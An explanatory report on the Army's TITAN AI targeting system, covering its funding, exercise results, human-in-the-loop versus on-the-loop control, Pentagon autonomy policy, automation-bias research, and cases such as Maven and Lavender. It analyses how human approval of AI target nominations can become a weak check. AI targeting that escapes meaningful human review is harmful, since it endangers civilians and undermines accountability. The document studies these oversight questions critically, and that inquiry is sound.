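The House Armed Services Committee's authorization bill, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, would cut $10 million from TITAN's procurement request, leaving $358.7 million. The bill labels the cut a "program decrease" and gives no reason. Defense One (2026) reported in August that House appropriators wanted to cut Pentagon procurement by $9.2 billion overall, while Senate appropriators had not yet released their version. The House total does not show how much appropriators wanted for TITAN. The size of the next production order will depend on the final amount for the program.

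### Project Convergence Capstone 6

Project Convergence is a series of large Army experiments with new technology. The sixth "capstone" event took place from July 20 to 29, 2026, at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert. The Army mainly wanted to test NGC2, its new command network, with a whole division. Troops from Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand were due to train alongside the Army's 4th Infantry Division, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026). About 10,000 people took part and used some 90 technologies against an opposing force, Army Times' *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale* reported.

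The Army spread several TITAN variants across the training area and connected them through NGC2's data mesh. Officials told Lawrence that this let the trucks cover more targets. Lipscomb said TITAN's targets reached the units, which could nominate and "execute" them. If so, the Army tested the whole path from an analyst's screen to a fires unit, and the path worked at least some of the time.

Officials did not say how many trucks took part, how many targets they nominated, how many of those nominations were correct or how long a nomination took to reach a fires unit. They said that TITAN covered "more" targets but did not give a basis for comparison. A successful connection is evidence that the radios and software interfaces work, but not that the targets are correct.

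When reporters asked what needed to improve, Lipscomb said that "some of it" might be tactics, techniques and procedures, the Army's term for how units do their jobs. He also mentioned changing "culture" so that units would accept and process what the technology gave them. He may have meant that soldiers hesitated to trust the nominations, or only that units had no agreed way of handling them. More training could solve the second problem, but if soldiers were hesitating, the Army would first need to know whether the nominations they doubted were wrong.

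### Independent evidence

Lipscomb and Maj. Dell Barnes, the product manager, described the results of a program they run. Palantir's Caleb Royster told Axios that TITAN had gone through "a tremendous amount of testing", but gave no results.

Two offices outside the program could check TITAN more independently. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic tests of major systems and reports on them to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office audits weapons programs. Neither the Army officials nor the companies cited findings from these offices when they announced production. The orders strongly suggest that the Army was satisfied with TITAN, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform in an independent test.

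The Pentagon's test office may also have less money for such work. The Department of War requested $112 million for operational test and evaluation in 2027, down from $336 million in 2026.

### Problems with NGC2

Soldiers and commanders have been more open about NGC2's problems. Their comments are about the network and its equipment, and don't show that TITAN had the same faults.

DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) draws on four days at Capstone 6 and interviews with dozens of soldiers, who found the live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful. But hardware overheated, connections dropped fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, said that some soldiers had cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. He was still positive about the system overall,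 and said in Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) that a shared view of friendly and enemy positions had "really worked" and had helped the division bring fires to bear.

On the last day of the exercise, the Army declared NGC2 ready to expand. Ellis called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), which also says the 10-month prototyping effort was over and I Corps headquarters would receive the network later in 2026. I Corps is based at Lewis-McChord, where the first TITAN arrived, so the base may be one of the first places where the two systems work together outside an experiment.

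Some parts of NGC2 may not reach other units. Joe Welch, who manages the Army's command-and-control programs, told DefenseScoop that it was easier to provide data and applications to higher headquarters than to provide radios and computers to lower levels. This could matter most for TITAN Basic crews, who serve those lower levels and depend on a network for satellite data.

NGC2 is also much more expensive than TITAN. Anduril developed the prototype for $99.6 million, and the Army requested $904 million for research and development in 2027, Army Times reported. With equipment purchases, the request comes to nearly $4 billion. The House authorization bill would cut $820 million from two purchasing lines, "C2 infrastructure" and "C2 transport". These lines share names with two of the network's four layers, and with the research money they total about $3.8 billion, though the budget does not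 label them as NGC2.

If Congress makes that cut, some units might receive TITAN before NGC2. They could probably still use TITAN, because in August 2024, before any division had the NGC2 prototype, the Army described the trucks as sending target nominations directly to fires networks. Officials have not said how that older route compares with the NGC2 route in speed or reliability.

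## Who decides what is struck, and is that control adequate?

An analyst approves the targets TITAN identifies and a commander decides whether to strike them, so people are formally in charge. But evidence from other systems gives some reason to doubt that they would catch the software's mistakes.

### In the loop or on the loop

A person is "in the loop" if the system waits for their approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if the system goes ahead unless they stop it. If a TITAN analyst left the workstation for five minutes, new target nominations would wait if the analyst were in the loop, but would go out if the analyst were on the loop.

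Barnes, the TITAN product manager, described human control over targeting in two ways when he spoke to reporters in August 2026. He said there would "always be a human on the loop" while TITAN identified and nominated targets, and then that the analyst would "always be the approving authority" for a target sent to fires. Lawrence explained the first phrase in its usual sense, that the system can run by itself within set limits while an analyst can intervene. But if the analyst is the approving authority, TITAN should not send any target to fires without the analyst's approval. Lipscomb, the project manager, made the account less clear by crediting "automated target nominations" for TITAN's speed.

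Barnes was most likely describing two stages, in which the software sorts objects without human input and the analyst then approves or denies what it recommends. He may also have used "on the loop" loosely. A setting that let crews switch TITAN from approval to supervision would matter much more, since a crew with a long queue would be tempted to use it. The Army has not said whether such a setting exists.

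| Decision | Who makes it, by the Army's account | If that person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Which objects the analyst sees | Software, using the characteristics of the target the analyst wants | The software keeps sorting |
| Which objects to nominate | The analyst | Nothing goes to fires, if approval works as Barnes described |
| Which nominations to attack | A commander | No attack |
| Who fires, and with what | The fires unit | No shot |

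The commander and the fires unit add protection only if they look at the evidence again. Christopher Trader, the warrant officer in charge of an early TITAN prototype, told Lee that trust rises "tenfold" when fires units "can simply receive the data that we provide" and pick a weapon. That is efficient, but if everyone after the analyst accepts the approval without reviewing the evidence, the analyst is the only human check on the target's identity.

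### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). As of March 2026, it had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person in the loop. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need that review. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

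TITAN probably falls outside the directive. It carries no weapon, and the directive excludes both unarmed platforms and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". However, the directive's glossary counts a weapon system as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy to cue possible targets to operators, which is close to what TITAN does. If a lawyer treated the truck, the network and the missile launcher as one weapon system, the directive's requirements for realistic testing and auditable technology would apply to TITAN's software. Even then, TITAN would not need the senior review as long as a person selected each target.

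*Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes closing this gap. They argue that people still read the directive as covering drones and munitions, although "the lethal decision is actually made" in the software that selects targets. They would count software as an autonomous weapon if it could select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition would still exclude a TITAN whose analyst has to approve every nomination, so the ambiguity in Barnes's remarks could have legal consequences.

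The directive is also due to change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 version on September 16. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has replaced it since, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules in December.

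A week after the memorandum, Sen. Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he worried a quick rewrite could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgment (Gallego, 2026). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI targeting effort, had a similar concern, according to Puresource News: "Speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen."

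Some senators want rules that would apply directly to systems like TITAN. Bill text published by the U.S. Senate (2026) in June would require a review of human judgment for "supporting" AI capabilities as well as for weapons. A Senate committee put rules for military AI into its version of the annual defense bill, while the House version left more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The association thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's language would pass.

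### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whether or not the directive covers the software behind it. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Both rules appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States never ratified, though it accepts the basic duties.

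These duties fall on people, so a commander cannot meet them by citing a high score on a screen. The law sets no percentage at which a target counts as verified. What is feasible also depends on the equipment available. If TITAN lets an analyst pull up a second sensor's view of a launcher in ten seconds, a commander who attacks without that view has a weaker excuse than one who would have had to wait two hours.

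### The case for AI in targeting

Defenders argue that there is too much data for analysts to handle without software. Analysts would leave most images unopened, and a launcher in an unopened image is missed just like one that a detector fails to flag. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), presents the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps as a model of what AI can do for fires. It argues that similar tools could speed up ammunition supply and air planning with fewer people "while maintaining quality and human judgement". An earlier CSET study, Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), reported that the corps' targeting cell did with about 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison covers output and staffing, and does not show that the smaller cell made fewer mistakes.

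Speed matters most against targets that move. Brig. Gen. Rory Crooks, who led the Army's long-range missile modernization, said in the U.S. Army's *Enabling Fires Modernization* that the new tools let commanders find valuable targets "in near real-time". During the war with Iran, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a claim that AI could turn hours or days of work "into seconds".

AI could also protect civilians. Software can compare several sensors for every target, where a busy analyst might check one, and requiring independent sensors to agree removes most false alarms. The software can flag a three-year-old photograph or a site on a no-strike list. It can also record what the analyst saw, how long the review took and who approved the target, details that are hard to reconstruct from sticky notes. Palantir now makes civilian protection part of its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's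 New Pitch* (2026).

Bondar and Mande also argue that Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." This supports experimenting in exercises more than it supports relying on an untested system in war.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission on September 16, 2026, that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Oliverio reported that Mysyshyn doubted whether one person supervising several AI systems could recognize a wrong recommendation in time. Her quoted remarks, like most of this debate, concern AI targeting in general and do not mention TITAN.

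Psychologists call the problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
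|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. These doctors were trained to read this kind of image and were not under fire. But their task may have been harder than telling a launcher from a bus, because they were choosing among several similar categories. The study measures how much a wrong suggestion can mislead someone reading an image, but it cannot give an error rate for TITAN.

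Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to military work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this over-reliance leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not hold for trained analysts. If it does, a short course on TITAN could leave soldiers more trusting than no course would, and the Army would need to teach them how the models fail. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked Congress for specialized AI training for people who work with targeting.

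The usual reply is that soldiers also distrust machines, which may be what Lipscomb meant by "culture". Both problems can exist in the same unit, since an analyst may ignore good recommendations in the first week and approve bad ones in the tenth. The Army could measure this by slipping known false targets into the queue during an exercise and counting how many the analysts reject. It would learn much more about human control from that test than from a promise that someone always presses the button.

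### Speed and volume

When software produces many targets, people can have less time to review each one. On the first day of the Iran campaign, Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets, according to The Decoder. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could finish in under six hours. It is not publicly known how long anyone spent reviewing them.

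Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although the officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a person formally approved every target, but that approval was a very weak check on the system's errors. TITAN looks for military equipment, not individuals, so its errors would be different, but an analyst with a long queue would face the same pressure to approve targets quickly.

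More nominations also mean more mistakes. If 6% are wrong, 50 nominations contain three errors and 1,000 contain 60. Halving the error rate would still leave 30 errors in 1,000. A defender of AI targeting can fairly answer that a commander who needs to hit 1,000 targets will do it with or without AI, so the system's errors should be compared with those analysts would make in the same rush. But making nominations easier to produce may also change how many targets a commander decides to attack.

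Faster software can give an analyst more time to check a target. If an enemy launcher moves every hour and TITAN finds it in ten minutes instead of two hours, an analyst could spend another ten minutes checking and leave 40 for the strike. Whether the crew uses that time to check depends on its orders, its staffing and how many targets are waiting.

### What the filter hides

An analyst can reject a bad recommendation but cannot act on an object that never appears on the screen. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a related problem in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students on a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to flag an event, students with the aid caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. Both groups had the information in front of them, but those with the aid had stopped looking for it.

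TITAN's software could miss a launcher, but missing a civilian may be worse. Barnes described software that looks for the characteristics of a target, which would not include a school bus parked beside a launcher. Unless the software also searches for signs of civilians, the analyst could receive a recommendation that correctly identifies the launcher but omits the bus. Analysts without software overlook things too, so the filter may still be an improvement. A unit could check by having someone review a random sample of what the filter discarded.

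### Maven and the school at Minab

The most important recent case is the US strike on a girls' school beside a Revolutionary Guard facility in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. A Tomahawk cruise missile killed at least 157 people, most of them children, and several counts are higher. The Pentagon relied on Maven in its campaign against Iran to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

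The available evidence suggests that the strike resulted from old intelligence more than from a detector mistaking a school for a base. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, wrote that investigators blamed a missed note from an analyst and systems that did not share data. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who also blamed humans. The cause is not settled, since the Pentagon had not released its findings five months after the strike, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

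Defenders of AI can also cite this case, because better-connected software might have shown the analyst's note to whoever approved the strike. But Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues against asking only whether the AI made the error, and treats the software as one part of a larger targeting system. That seems right, because a recommendation can accurately summarize a database that is wrong, and a person who approves it using the same database adds no new information.

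The lesson applies only partly to TITAN. The school was a fixed building, while TITAN mainly looks for recent signs of equipment that moves. A launcher photographed five minutes ago is identified from a recent sensor image rather than an old file, but TITAN's users would still depend on older records for the buildings and people around it.

In the one published comparison of Maven with people, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, according to UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a Spanish reprint of a Military Times article. Bloomberg reported the same figures in early 2024, so they are probably a poor guide to current models. The figures also don't cover how accurate analysts are when working with the software, which matters most for a system like TITAN.

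### Who is responsible for a mistake?

Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, sees legal and moral accountability as the big question, RTÉ reported. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that a compressed kill chain can make it hard to establish whether anyone really exercised judgment before a strike.

Under the Pentagon's AI principles, which the 2023 directive repeats, personnel are responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. With TITAN, the analyst is responsible for nominating a target and the commander for attacking it. But fault is hard to prove after a strike that should not have happened, because each person involved can have a fair defense. The analyst may have acted reasonably in approving the target on a misleading recommendation, the commander may have reasonably trusted the analyst, and the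 engineers who set the model's threshold were not there.

If the Army kept the image, the recommendation, the model version and the time each person took, investigators could tell a careless approval from a reasonable one. Chapa warned that even with such a record, it can be hard to reconstruct why a complex model produced a particular recommendation, and that small changes in its input can change the output substantially. Investigators don't always need that explanation, because to judge the analyst they mainly need to know what was on the screen. The Army has not said whether TITAN saves this information.
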